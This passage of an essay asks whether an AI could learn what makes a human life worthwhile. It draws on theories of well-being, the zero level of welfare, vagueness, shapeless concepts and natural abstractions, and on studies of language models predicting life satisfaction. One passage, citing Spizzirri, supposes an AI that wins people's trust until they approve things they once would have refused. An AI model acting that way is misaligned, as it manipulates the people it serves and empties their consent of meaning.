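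The last three lives are deliberately unusual. Most people enjoy having friends and also want to have them, so the theories tend to agree about most lives. *Hedonism* observes that it is very hard to think of a time when your life was going badly but you felt great. This is usually true, though the deceived man may be an exception.

### What surveys add

Philosophers often treat the experience machine as a refutation of hedonism. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) says that most people are averse to plugging in. It also suggests imagining that you are the last person alive, so that duties to other people don't influence your answer.

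Surveys support the claim about aversion, but they also suggest that part of the aversion is a preference for the life one already has. When the philosopher Dan Weijers put Nozick's question to people in a study published in 2014, 84% said they would not connect. In 2010, Felipe De Brigard had asked students to imagine learning that they had been on such a machine all along, and to choose between staying and returning to reality. About half chose to stay. When he told them that in reality they were prisoners, nearly nine in ten did. Still, if experience were all that mattered to people, it would be strange for half of them to risk leaving a pleasant life for an unknown one.

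Other studies suggest that ordinary words for well-being mix several ideas. Jonathan Phillips, Joshua Knobe and colleagues found that people are less willing to call someone happy if she lives immorally, even when her feelings are the same. In 2013, Shigehiro Oishi and colleagues compared dictionary definitions of "happiness" from 30 countries and found that 24 included good luck. American English had largely lost this meaning. An AI that learned "happy" and an AI that learned its translation in another language might therefore learn somewhat different meanings.

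None of these studies asked people from different cultures to judge the same ordinary lives, which is the evidence a designer would most want. They found disagreement about unusual cases and differences between words, but we can't infer from either how often people would disagree about the baker.

### Where is zero?

Labelling lives "worthwhile" or "not worthwhile", as the table does, presupposes a level of well-being at which lives begin to be worthwhile. Philosophers usually discuss this level as the zero point, where a life becomes worth living. Its location can matter a great deal. Parfit pointed out that if the highest total of well-being is best, a huge population with lives "barely worth living" is better than a smaller one with excellent lives. For example, two trillion lives at level 1 have a higher total than ten billion lives at level 100. But if we have placed zero two units too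 low, the two trillion lives are really at level −1, and creating them would be a catastrophe.

"Barely worth living" can mean at least two things, according to *Weighing Lives*, a discussion in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book by the philosopher John Broome. A life may be only just worth continuing for the person who has it, or only just good enough that adding it makes the world better. We might judge that someone has good reason to go on living and still think it would have been better not to create a life like hers. A third possible threshold is the level at which a life is exactly as good for the person as never existing. "Enjoying a worthwhile life" probably sets a higher standard than any of these, since many people have reason to go on living without having what most of us would call a worthwhile life.

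It is also unclear whether being alive has any value in itself. *The Neutrality of Life* argues that it doesn't. If it did, either a very short life of pure suffering would be worth living, or a long enough life without pleasure, knowledge or any other good would be better than a good human life.

Many people feel that over a wide range of wellbeing levels, adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse. Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, shows that these additions can't all leave the world *equally* good. Suppose adding Cain at either level 1 or level 3 would leave the world exactly as good as before. The two enlarged worlds would then be equally good. But the world with Cain at level 3 is better, because he is better off and nobody is worse off. So there is at most one level at which adding a person leaves the world exactly as good as before.

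One could reply that the worlds with and without Cain are *incommensurable*, which means that neither is better and they are not equally good either. Broome thinks this reply has an unacceptable consequence, which Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, illustrates with numbers like these:

| World | Adam | Eve | Cain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | does not exist |
| B | 3 | 4 | 1 |
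| C | 3 | 3 | 3 |

C is better than B, because Cain gains more than Eve loses and everyone ends up equal. B is not worse than A, because it only adds Cain at a neutral level. So C is not worse than A. But going from A to C harms Eve and adds a neutral life, and Broome thinks that a bad change plus a neutral change should make the world worse. He therefore replaces the neutral range with a single neutral level, though Bykvist (2007) reports that Broome considers its exact location vague. Rabinowicz defends the range.

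That dispute is about adding people to the world, but the argument about equality also applies to what is good for one person. Rabinowicz allows that there may be a range of levels, rather than a single zero point, at which a life is neither better nor worse for someone than non-existence. If so, there will be no yes-or-no answer to whether some people's lives are worth living.

### Three ways to have no agreed answer

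When people disagree about whether a life is worthwhile, the word "worthwhile" may be ambiguous or vague, or they may mean the same thing by it but hold different beliefs. If one person says the surgeon's life is worthwhile and another denies it, we can ask each whether they mean worthwhile for her patients or for her. If the disagreement disappears once they answer, that suggests the word is ambiguous.

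Vagueness is different because asking people what they mean doesn't help. In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, Broome explains it by comparing a reddish orange with a series of colours running from pure red to bluish purple. The first colours are definitely redder than the orange and the last ones definitely aren't, but some in between are borderline. We could draw a precise line at many places among the borderline colours without misusing "redder". Broome calls each such line a *sharpening*, and a statement is definitely true if it is true on every sharpening.

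Broome thinks the same account explains hard choices. A student of Jean-Paul Sartre's had to choose between caring for his mother in occupied France and escaping to join the Free French. If the journey is safe enough, leaving is better, and if it is dangerous enough, staying is better. In between, Broome thinks it is vague which is better. Other philosophers think that in some of these cases it is definitely false that either option is better.

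They can point to the small improvement test, which *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes. If staying and leaving were equally good, a slightly safer journey should make leaving better. If the student still has no preference, the options weren't equal. We can also apply the test to zero. A woman might have severe chronic pain and wonderful friends, and we might be unable to say whether her life is worth living. If her painkillers then start to work slightly better and we still can't say, her life was not exactly at zero before.

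The test shows that the options aren't definitely equal, but not whether Broome is right about why. The explanation matters to a designer who wants to draw a precise line for W anyway. Any line within the border zone is an acceptable sharpening on Broome's account, but on the rival account, a line that ranks two incommensurable lives implies something definitely false.

The argument about the experience machine is about what is good for people, and doesn't come from ambiguity or vagueness in the word "worthwhile". If we stopped using the word and talked only about pleasant lives and accomplished lives, a hedonist and a list theorist would agree that the novelist on the machine has a pleasant life but not an accomplished one. They would still disagree about whether to want that life for their own children, so their dispute doesn't depend on the word.

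Calhoun (2022), in *Theorizing About Meaning in Life*, notes that philosophers who write about meaningful lives often accuse one another of discussing a different subject, such as happy, excellent or worthwhile lives. She thinks this happens because they don't have many shared judgements to test their theories against, whereas moral philosophers agree about many right and wrong acts. Even so, she finds plenty of agreement about which activities deserve a positive evaluation, and the disagreement is about which kind of value they have. That is fairly encouraging for W, because a designer could tolerate some confusion about whether to call a good life "meaningful" or "worthwhile" as long as people recognised it as good.

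### When every reading agrees

We can use Broome's idea of definite truth to work out how much of W is determinate. Suppose we score each of the five lives from −10 to 10 for pleasure, fulfilled desires and objective goods. Suppose also that an acceptable reading of W is a weighted average of the three scores, with weights that add up to 1 and are each at least 0.2. A life is worthwhile on that reading if its average is above zero.

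| Life | Pleasure | Desires | Objective goods | Lowest and highest average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6.4 to 6.8 |
| Prisoner | −10 | −9 | −8 | −9.4 to −8.6 |
| Novelist on the machine | 9 | −3 | −4 | −1.2 to 4.0 |
| Painter | −2 | 6 | 8 | 1.6 to 5.6 |
| Grass-counter | 5 | 7 | −3 | 0.6 to 4.6 |

The baker, the painter and the grass-counter definitely have worthwhile lives, the prisoner definitely doesn't, and only the novelist's case is undecided. A strict hedonist would object to the minimum weights, since they assume that pleasure is not the only thing that matters. If we let any theory have all the weight, the painter and the grass-counter become undecided too. The strict hedonist might also object to the whole method, because she thinks the other readings are mistakes rather than ways to make a vague word precise. A designer can still use the method as a precaution,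 without claiming that every reading is equally correct.

Comparisons are more determinate than verdicts on single lives. Moving the prisoner onto the machine raises all three scores, so it is an improvement on every reading, including strict hedonism. Moving the baker onto the machine lowers her average on every reading that gives each theory a weight of at least 0.2. So the AI would know whether to move each of them without knowing whether life on the machine is worthwhile. Similarly, nearly all of De Brigard's students preferred the machine to a prison.

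This would be enough for a lot of useful work. An AI that acted only when the result was an improvement under every acceptable reading could treat infections, relieve pain and help lonely people find friends. But this would not be enough to decide the painter's case. Suppose a drug would cure her misery but end her interest in art, changing her scores from −2, 6 and 8 to 5, 1 and 0. That is an improvement if pleasure has a weight of 0.6 and a loss if objective goods have that weight instead, so the AI would have to leave her alone or ask her.

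Present AI systems have trouble recognising cases like hers. Wang argues that an AI designed as an optimiser can't identify a hard choice. If it combines its objectives into one score, it always finds that one option is better or that they are equal. If it instead lists every option that no other option beats on all objectives, it can't tell hard choices from easy ones. Preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake would both be on the list, even though the choice between them is easy, because only the second provides cake. Training data add to the problem. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that people who compare answers for AI companies generally have to pick a winner and can't reply that the options are incomparable. This would be easy to change by giving raters of lives a button for "neither, and not equal".

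### Do plural values defeat every fixed specification?

In *The Specification Trap* (2026, first posted in December 2025), Spizzirri starts from Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. A utility function ranks all outcomes, so if human values leave some outcomes unranked, no utility function can represent those values completely. Spizzirri concludes that optimising towards any fixed specification of values is not enough to keep a powerful AI aligned with what people care about.

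He accepts that a system could *represent* plural values by keeping several objectives separate, as the three scores do. But he thinks that when it has to act, it must use hidden weights, pick arbitrarily or ask a human every time. He objects that hidden weights bring back the common measure that Berlin rejected, arbitrary picking abandons the claim to follow human values, and asking about every decision takes too long.

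The first step is weaker than it looks. Wang points out that incommensurability holds between options, not objectives. Apples and oranges differ in kind, yet a shopper may have a clear preference between any two baskets of them. Similarly, the baker's life may be clearly better than the prisoner's even if pleasure and achievement have no common unit. Plural values create a difficulty only for pairs of lives that people can't rank, and Broome would say that even those comparisons are merely vague.

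A specification can also be determinate without ranking everything. The rule that each weight must be at least 0.2 is precise but leaves the painter's treatment undecided. So Spizzirri's argument counts against a single utility function, but not against a specification that determines which comparisons have no answer.

Picking arbitrarily doesn't always go against a person's values, either. If two holidays are incommensurable, tossing a coin is reasonable. A coin toss seems much less fitting for Sartre's student or the painter, but a person faces few enough decisions of that importance that an AI could ask about them.

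Picking arbitrarily is dangerous when choices come in a series. Suppose an AI treats the painter because neither life is better than the other. It then reverses the treatment for the same reason, but the reversal leaves her slightly worse off than she was at the start. Each step looked permissible, but together they harmed her. The AI could avoid this by remembering the options it has turned down and never accepting anything definitely worse than one of them.

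Spizzirri's point about *freezing* a specification is harder to answer. He says a specification falls into the trap when it stops changing in response to the process it governs. His example is consent. An AI that must get people's approval may become so good at winning their trust that they approve of things they would once have refused. The original rule, "get explicit approval", doesn't distinguish such approval from free consent. A fixed set of weights for pleasure, desires and objective goods has the same weakness. If an AI can change what the painter wants, it can raise her score for fulfilled desires without giving her anything she wants now.

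## Could a learner that lacks human concerns find the pattern?

Whoever scored the baker's life and the prisoner's already cared about friendship, pain and achievement. An AI may lack these concerns. In 1981, the philosopher John McDowell gave a reason to think that such a learner could study any number of worthwhile lives and still be unable to tell whether the next life is worthwhile.

### Kicking a dog and forgetting an invitation

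McDowell accepted that evaluative facts depend on other facts. If two lives are alike in every other respect, either both are worthwhile or neither is. But this leaves open what worthwhile lives have in common. Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* discusses the idea, usually credited to McDowell, that the things an evaluative word applies to may have nothing in common that anyone could state without evaluative language. Philosophers call such words *shapeless*.

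Cruelty is a standard example. Margaret Little points out that people can be cruel by kicking a dog, by mocking someone who is easily hurt, or even by forgetting to send a party invitation. A doctor who performs a spinal tap also causes pain, but isn't being cruel. In an example from Simon Kirchin, refusing to share chocolate with a child who desperately wants it might be cruel. Refusing can be kind if the chocolate may rot her teeth, but sharing may be kinder if someone has just hurt her feelings. Kirchin thinks such complications could go on indefinitely. Debbie Roberts finds it implausible that an outsider could learn to copy how insiders use a word like "cruel", and suggests that this is because there is no pattern to detect.

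McDowell's idea is a problem for an AI learning the word "cruel" only if it means that cruel acts share no pattern that can be described in neutral terms. It may mean only that someone can understand "cruel" without being able to give such a description. In that case, a machine might still discover a pattern that isn't part of the word's meaning, just as chemists discovered the composition of water long after people understood the word. Väyrynen finds no direct argument in the literature for the stronger claim. McDowell argued only that nothing rules it out, and Kirchin that it is true for all we know.

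### Learning from finitely many examples

Jackson, Pettit and Michael Smith argue in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) that there must be a pattern. Tsu (2012) explains their reasoning in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*. People can recognise new games after encountering only a limited number, and the best explanation is that games have something in common. The common feature may be very complicated, and may be an either-or. If some games are competitive, some need skill and the rest are just fun, then all games share the feature of being competitive, needing skill or being fun. The same should hold for "cruel" and "worthwhile".

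Counting cases supports part of this argument. If worthwhile lives were an arbitrary selection from a trillion kinds of life, a learner could infer nothing from labelled examples about the kinds it hadn't seen. People who learned the word "worthwhile" from different examples would agree about new cases only by luck, but they agree about most of them.

One of Tsu's replies in defence of shapelessness comes from Jay Garfield, who argues that people can learn a pattern only if it is short and clear, and that it is then puzzling that nobody has stated it. Neural networks have weakened this reply, because they recognise cats using patterns that are spread across millions of numbers and that nobody has written down as a rule.

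Other replies draw on psychology and logic. Eleanor Rosch found that people identify robins as birds faster than they identify penguins, which suggests that they compare new cases with typical ones instead of checking for a feature that all birds share. John Horty argues that being competent with a word means grasping rules that have exceptions, such as "birds fly". These may well be better accounts of how people use words. But a machine can also learn how closely something resembles a typical bird, or when a rule has an exception, so neither account helps to show that a learner without human concerns couldn't find the pattern.

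Tsu also objects that an either-or feature may be trivial. Jadeite and nephrite are different minerals, and "jade" applies to both, but "jadeite or nephrite" seems too easy to construct to count as a common feature. If it counts, one could say that all worthwhile lives share the feature of being exactly like Ana's, or exactly like Ben's, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) reports general agreement that giant lists of this kind aren't moral principles, partly because they contain so much irrelevant detail. But the two cases clearly differ for a learner, who can use "jadeite or nephrite" to classify the next stone but can't work out the rest of a list of lives from part of it.

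Väyrynen's argument is more reassuring for AI. He says that "painful", and perhaps even "horse" and "red", also resist definition in terms that don't already presuppose them. Some anatomical terms may too, because a structure can develop normally even after a gene that usually contributes to it has been knocked out. If so, the difficulty of defining "cruel" isn't specific to value terms. Machines recognise horses very well without a definition, so the lack of one for W doesn't show that they couldn't learn W.

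### A pattern that runs through people

Jackson, Pettit and Smith are probably right that something guides human learners, but that guidance may come partly from the learners' own reactions as well as from the lives they judge. McDowell thought that people can extend a word to new cases because they share interests, feelings, a sense of humour and a sense of what matters. Tsu gives the example of an elderly man who puts on colourful clothes and dances for his aged parents. A Chinese observer would recognise filial piety, but a foreigner might watch several performances, notice what they have in common and still not see why the term applies.

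Colour shows how a pattern can depend on people and still be open to an outsider. A mixture of red and green light can look exactly like pure yellow light, although the two have no wavelength in common. Physics alone gives no reason to group them together. The reason is that human eyes have three types of cone cell, and two lights match in colour, under the same viewing conditions, if they have the same value of this sum for each type:

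sum over all wavelengths of (strength of the light × sensitivity of the cone)

A machine with these three sensitivity curves can predict which lights will match without ever having seen yellow. McNaughton and Rawling observe in *Naturalism and Normativity* that grouping tin openers together makes no sense in terms of physics, which has no notion of purpose. A machine that has learned what people use tin openers for can still recognise one, even though it has no need for food.

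We can use description lengths to express how much an outsider would have to learn. Let H be a full description of how humans respond to things, and let K(W | H) be the length of the shortest description of W for someone who already has H. Then, give or take a few bits,

K(W) ≤ K(H) + K(W | H)

For a human child, who starts with much of H built in, only the last term matters, and it may be small. An outsider may need K(H) as well. The human genome gives a very rough idea of its size, at least for the inborn part: about three billion letters of two bits each, or six billion bits. If the description were that long, an outsider would need about 416 billion labelled lives under the earlier bound, several times the number of people who have ever lived. So a list of lives marked "worthwhile" or "not worthwhile" is a poor way to teach an outsider. But an AI can also learn about human responses from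 novels, letters, court records and arguments between friends, none of which need labels. For such an AI, shapelessness would be a problem that enough evidence about people could solve.

I see no reason why an accurate model of human responses wouldn't be as good as sharing them for deciding which lives are worthwhile. Anthropologists can predict which foods a community will find disgusting without feeling disgust themselves. McDowell compared moral knowledge to perception, saying that a good person simply sees what a situation calls for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the reply that one can also just see that a sentence is ungrammatical, even though grammar follows rules. Language models write grammatical English without having grown up among English speakers.

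However, insiders can be wrong about their own words, as Väyrynen notes, so a perfect model of their first reactions would repeat their mistakes. For example, people would think that the widow who hides her misery is doing well. A more useful model would predict what they would think once they knew how she felt. But when people disagree, someone would still have to decide whose responses to model. Sharing human responses doesn't settle this either, since people on both sides have them.

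### Would any mind arrive at the same summaries?

An AI might not need a model of human responses if W were a category that almost any intelligent system would find useful. John Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis* offers some hope of this. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a critique of the hypothesis, summarises it as the claim that a wide variety of cognitive systems should converge on certain compact summaries of the world that are useful for prediction. For example, a gas contains far too many molecules to track, but a single number, its temperature, captures most of the information about them that helps predict what happens elsewhere in the container.

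Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn part of this idea into a theorem. Alice and Bob each have a model of two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and their models give the same probabilities for everything they might observe there. But each model explains the observations with its own hidden variable, or *latent*. Alice wants a guarantee that Bob's latent contains all the information in hers, whatever latent he uses. She can have one exactly when her latent L meets two conditions:

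- *Mediation*: once we know L, X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂.
- *Redundancy*: we can work out L from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that meets both conditions *natural*. Temperature nearly meets both conditions if X₁ and X₂ are two well-separated regions of a gas. We can measure it from either region alone, and once we know it, we can learn almost nothing about the molecules in one region from the detailed motion of those in the other.

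The guarantee holds because Bob's latent must also satisfy mediation, so it must contain everything that X₁ and X₂ share. Redundancy means that X₁ and X₂ each contain Alice's latent, L, so Bob's latent must contain L too. Redundancy is also necessary, because Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, and both choices determine L only if redundancy holds.

The theorem also covers approximate cases. Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch nearly determines the majority result of the first, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The theorem implies that knowing the coin's bias would leave an uncertainty of no more than about 0.12 bits about that result.

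To apply this to W, let X₁ and X₂ be the two halves of a person's year. Suppose the halves share only two facts, whether she has friends and whether she mostly feels pleasure, and either half reveals both. Suppose also each fact is true of 50% of people, independently of the other. The pair of facts is then a natural latent. If W applies to people for whom both are true, any mind that fully explains the connection between the halves must have enough information to work out whether W applies to her.

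But W is not natural in this example. Three quarters of people lack it, and they could have friends without pleasure, pleasure without friends, or neither. So after we learn W, the two halves still share 0.75 × log₂ 3, or about 1.19 bits of information. W is also one of 16 predicates that depend only on these two facts, including "mostly feels pleasure". The theorem gives W no advantage over the other 15, so an AI could have all the information it needed to define W but no reason to pick it out.

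Wentworth draws a similar distinction. He is fairly confident that the things people care about are natural abstractions, but less sure that human values themselves are. Charlie Steiner has worried that there may be too many similar abstractions for the idea to help much with alignment. A reply, *Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions*, argues that AI systems should use the most natural one. It guesses that this is a minimal summary of the values we would be happy, if fully informed, for a powerful system to pursue, rather than those values themselves. Even if that guess is right, the summary could leave out the feature that distinguishes the man on the drip.

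The theorem also applies only when natural latents exist, and they don't always. Alice and Bob must also divide the world into the same parts and make the same predictions about what they will observe in them. An AI that predicts people much better than we do would not meet that last condition. AI models are becoming more similar, but this doesn't settle whether a learner without human concerns would find the pattern, because the models mostly learn from the same human writing and pictures. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that the field has the equivalent of only one to ten full-time researchers, and lists other recent attempts at a theory of concepts, including Sam Eisenstat's work on "condensation".

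If W turned out to be natural, designers could try the plan in *Convergence of abstractions*. They would train a system whose model of the world represents human values accurately enough, then build a simpler optimiser around it that uses this representation as its goal. This resembles Armstrong's idea of borrowing an AI's definition of "human". The plan's proponents call it far from sufficient for safety.

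### Two planets and one word

A related philosophical proposal about what evaluative words refer to grew out of a thought experiment by Putnam. He imagined a Twin Earth where the clear liquid in lakes and taps is a chemical other than H₂O. People there use "water" to mean that chemical, so they don't disagree with us when they say "water isn't H₂O".

In the early 1990s, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons described a *Moral* Twin Earth to challenge Richard Boyd's view that a moral word refers to whatever property causally regulates how people use it. Suppose that on Earth, the property that regulates "right" has to do with good consequences. The people of Moral Twin Earth feel guilt more readily than we do and sympathy less readily, and conformity to certain duties regulates their use of "right". On Boyd's view, the two peoples are using "right" to talk about different properties. But if they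 said that it was right to let five people die rather than break a promise, and we said that it was wrong, this would seem to be a real disagreement.

Mark van Roojen, and later Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson, responded by extending Lewis's idea that some properties are easier to refer to than others. If one moral property is far easier to refer to than its rivals, both communities may mean that property by "right", and at least one of them would then be using the word wrongly in some cases. If the same holds for W, a community that judged lives mainly by pleasure and one that judged them mainly by achievement could still be disagreeing about the same condition.

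The main objection is that it is hard to find an independent reason why a moral property should be so eligible. If eligibility depends on closeness to physics, as Lewis thought, being worthwhile is not very eligible. If ethics has its own eligible properties, we need a way to identify them without assuming the moral theory we prefer. Magnetism also has to be weighed against usage. If the twins' usage fit their own property well enough to outweigh any difference in eligibility, they would still seem to disagree with us. This suggests that the disagreement comes from the role both words play in deciding what to do, rather than from both words referring to the same highly eligible property.

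Even if magnetism is true, it does more to make the meaning determinate than to help an AI learn it. An AI trained by a community that had always judged lives by pleasure would learn to pick out pleasant lives. Its word for a worthwhile life might have referred to the better condition all along, but the AI would still put people on the drip.

### Asking instead of guessing

People who are unsure what someone else wants can usually ask. LaCroix (2024), in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, argues that robust value alignment is impossible without linguistic communication. He treats alignment as a version of the *principal-agent problem*, which arises when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, to act on its behalf. For example, a job applicant may know things about her abilities that the employer doesn't, and an employee may do things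 that the employer can't observe. The employer and employee may also both know what happened but be unable to prove it to a court.

According to LaCroix, these gaps in information matter more than conflicting values. In the standard economic model, a principal who knows everything the agent knows can write a contract that makes the agent behave as the principal wants, even if their goals differ. Things can also go wrong when the two share a goal. Suppose the principal picks one of a million numbers, and both win a prize if the agent guesses it. Without communication, the agent has a one-in-a-million chance, but an agent who can ask yes-or-no questions needs at most 20 to find the number. Language is useful here because people can combine words to express almost any distinction they need.

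The claim about contracts is the weakest part of the argument when applied to AI. It depends on the principal being able to enforce the contract, which may not be possible with a very powerful system. LaCroix acknowledges that the economic model is an idealisation. The argument works better for the question of learning W, where the only difficulty is missing information. Watching what people do is a poor substitute for talking to them, because many goals can explain the same behaviour.

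Babies don't speak, but parents can look after them because babies' needs are fairly simple and their parents have the same kind of body and many of the same feelings. An AI would have much less in common with the people it was trying to help. LaCroix similarly thinks that agents need richer language when they have less common ground.

He regards language as necessary for alignment but obviously not enough. Language models can already hold the conversations he has in mind, so an AI could ask the painter about her life. It couldn't always check her answer, and if she and the AI had learned "worthwhile" from communities as different as Earth and Moral Twin Earth, even an honest "yes" could mislead it. The AI would learn more by asking whether she would take a drug that cured her misery but ended her interest in art, because her answer would depend much less on what either of them meant by "worthwhile".

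## How well do present AI systems judge whether a life is going well?

An AI that asked the painter about her life would still have to turn her answers into a judgement. Researchers have tested a simpler version of this task by giving language models facts about real people and having the models estimate how satisfied those people are with their lives.

*Simulating human well-being with large language models* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) tested how well four models (Gemma 3 27B, LLaMA 3.3 70B, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku) could predict a person's life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10. The data came from 64,000 people in the World Values Survey, 1,000 from each of 64 countries. The models based each prediction on a profile drawn from the person's survey answers, including age, education, health, income, religion and how free the person felt.

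A prediction error means little without a baseline. As *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) points out, people with the same background give different answers, so no method can predict everyone, and even a lookup of what similar people usually say does fairly well. Pataranutaporn and colleagues compared the models with a simple linear regression, fitted to 80% of the respondents and tested on the rest. The regression was wrong by 1.37 points on average, and the language models by 1.57 to 1.80. The biggest gap, 0.43 points, is about as large as the effect of losing a job or getting married. The comparison favours the regression, which was fitted to about 51,000 people's satisfaction scores, while the language models were given none. The survey's own scale also starts at 1 rather than 0, which may have added a little error.

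All the methods, especially the language models, did worst on people who rated their lives 4 or below. These are the people an AI promoting worthwhile lives would most need to find. The models also gave the wrong weight to many facts.

| Fact about the person | Link with satisfaction in the survey | Link in the models' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling free and in control | strong | too weak |
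| Higher income | steep rise | too flat |
| More education | weak once other facts are known | too strong in most models |
| Unemployment or poor health | lower satisfaction | lower by too much |
| Country, with other facts held equal | from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 above | mostly within 0.5 points of the United States |

Mexicans, Colombians and Peruvians were more satisfied than the models predicted, while Ethiopians, Iraqis and Zimbabweans were less satisfied. Errors were generally larger in poorer countries with less internet access, probably because people there have written less of the text that models learn from. In those countries extra income goes with a larger rise in satisfaction, but the models predicted almost the same rise everywhere.

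### Unicorn voices and dinosaur companions

Pataranutaporn and colleagues suspected that the models were relying on similarities between words. To test this, they gave the models fake research papers claiming, for example, that people who listen to unicorn voices are more satisfied with life and people with a dinosaur companion are less satisfied. They then asked the models about people with habits in between. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, lists these habits, including detecting whispers from fairy friends and keeping an ancient dragon as a pet. Claude's predictions barely changed, but the satisfaction predicted by the other three models changed smoothly from one end of the list to the other, and in the opposite direction when the researchers reversed the fake papers' claims.

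The researchers conclude that models treat similar wording as if it meant similar concepts. The experiment shows that the models generalise by similarity, but I doubt it shows that they lack the concept of life satisfaction. Someone who knew nothing about dragons except what those papers said about unicorns and dinosaurs might reasonably guess the same way. The mistakes about education and income are better evidence, because the survey shows the right answers.

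When the researchers told Claude that people in sub-Saharan Africa tend to be less satisfied with their lives than people in most of the world, its errors there fell substantially, though a gap remained. Its predictions also changed for Latin America and other regions that the added sentence didn't name. A designer who corrects one belief about W this way would therefore have to recheck the AI's other judgements.

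### One best guess for everyone alike

Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, tested six newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 93,901 people from 66 countries and territories. The models' predictions varied much less than people's answers. Within an income group, the standard deviation of people's answers averaged 2.17 points. For the models, it ranged from 0.86 to 1.64 points, which is 24% to 60% lower.

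The models' predictions vary too little partly because each is a single best guess. Suppose ten people have identical profiles, but five rate their lives 5 and the others rate theirs 9. A system that gives its best guess from the profile will predict the same number for all ten. Powdthavee found that predictions from regressions fitted to the survey also varied too little. The models may also have had too little information about each person, and three of them ran with their reasoning switched off.

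Satisfaction varies more among poor people than among most richer ones, and the models did reproduce this subtle pattern. When Powdthavee removed income from the profiles of 2,000 people, the pattern in Claude's predictions hardly changed, so it must have come from other details such as jobs, education and hardship. The models also roughly identified which income groups contained the most people who were very dissatisfied, but their estimates of how many there were were often wrong.

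High accuracy can hide a failure to identify dissatisfied people. *Predicting life satisfaction using machine learning and explainable AI* (2025) reports 93.8% accuracy on a Danish government survey of 19,000 people, but a macro F1 score of only 73%. Macro F1 measures how well a system finds the members of each category without including others, and it counts rare categories as much as common ones. If 92% of people were satisfied, a rule that called everybody satisfied would be 92% accurate, but its macro F1 would be about 48% because it would miss every dissatisfied person.

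### Which life would you prefer?

In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) showed Americans pairs of short stories about completed lives and asked, "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" The stories described work, family, friendships and death, and the researchers varied details such as income and age at death. They analysed 29,748 choices by 2,907 people and gave GPT-5.4 the same pairs.

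Two people who saw the same pair of lives chose the same one 61% of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed with a randomly chosen person about 66% of the time when it answered immediately, and 68% when it reasoned first. So the model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did.

One reason is that people are inconsistent. People shown the same pair again four weeks later made the same choice only 74% of the time. After allowing for this, Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that in an average pair, 80% of people truly prefer one life and 20% the other. They estimate that GPT-5.4 picked the majority's choice in 86% of pairs without reasoning and 92% with it, though both figures have a standard error of about 12 percentage points.

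The model was much less useful for identifying who was in the minority. Giving it each person's age, sex, marital status and number of children did not meaningfully improve its predictions, and neither did adding their answers to eight questions about attitudes to work, money, risk and long life. An AI like this might correctly predict that most people would prefer a pleasant life to the painter's and still fail to predict that she wouldn't.

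Reasoning also made some judgements less like people's. When GPT-5.4 answered immediately, it valued extra years of life, relative to income, about 1.4 times as highly as people did, and this rose to about 2.3 times when it reasoned first. Without reasoning, the order of the stories affected its choices about five times as much as it affected people's, and in the opposite direction.

AI systems may judge people's well-being better from what they say about their lives than from a list of facts about them. *Predicting Psychological Well-Being from Spontaneous Speech using LLMs* (2026) reports that language models could estimate people's scores on a standard well-being questionnaire from transcripts of their speech. The correlation with the real scores reached 0.8 for transcripts that contained a lot of information, although the estimates were systematically too low.

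### Scoring advice for a good life

Some benchmarks test whether a model's answers would help people live well. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025) introduces one of these, the Flourishing AI Benchmark. The technology company Gloo directed the research. The benchmark follows the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele in defining flourishing as "a state in which all aspects of a person's life are good".

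That is a much higher standard than W. The tired parent isn't flourishing by this definition, because some parts of her life are going badly. The definition also uses the word "good" without settling which theory of well-being is right, so somebody has to decide what counts as good in each part of life. A high score therefore shows that a model's advice fits the developers' idea of a good life. The paper calls the benchmark a starting point.

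### Finding grief without the word

Researchers have also looked inside models for representations of how people feel. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions and recorded its activations, the numbers it calculates as it processes text. For each emotion they then calculated

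emotion vector = average activations for stories about this emotion − average activations across all the emotions

They also removed patterns that were common in emotionally neutral text. The result is a direction in the model's internal state, and they can measure how strongly any new text activates it.

A vector that responds to stories about grief might represent grief, or only words like "grief" and "tears". *AIPsy-Affect* (2026) points out that texts containing emotion words can't distinguish these possibilities, just as pictures of only black cats and white dogs can't show whether a network has learned species or colour. Texts that describe the emotion without naming it solve this problem.

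In *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) tested six small open models on 96 short scenes that convey emotions without naming them. In one, a woman sits at a table set for two, with an untouched plate, a photo and a small urn across from her. Simple classifiers trained on the models' activations perfectly separated these scenes from 96 neutral ones. The classifiers were slightly worse at identifying which of eight emotions a scene conveyed than at identifying emotions in texts that named them, and the drop was smaller in the larger models. So the models weren't relying only on emotion words, although one psychologist wrote all the scenes, and real people's situations are often less clear.

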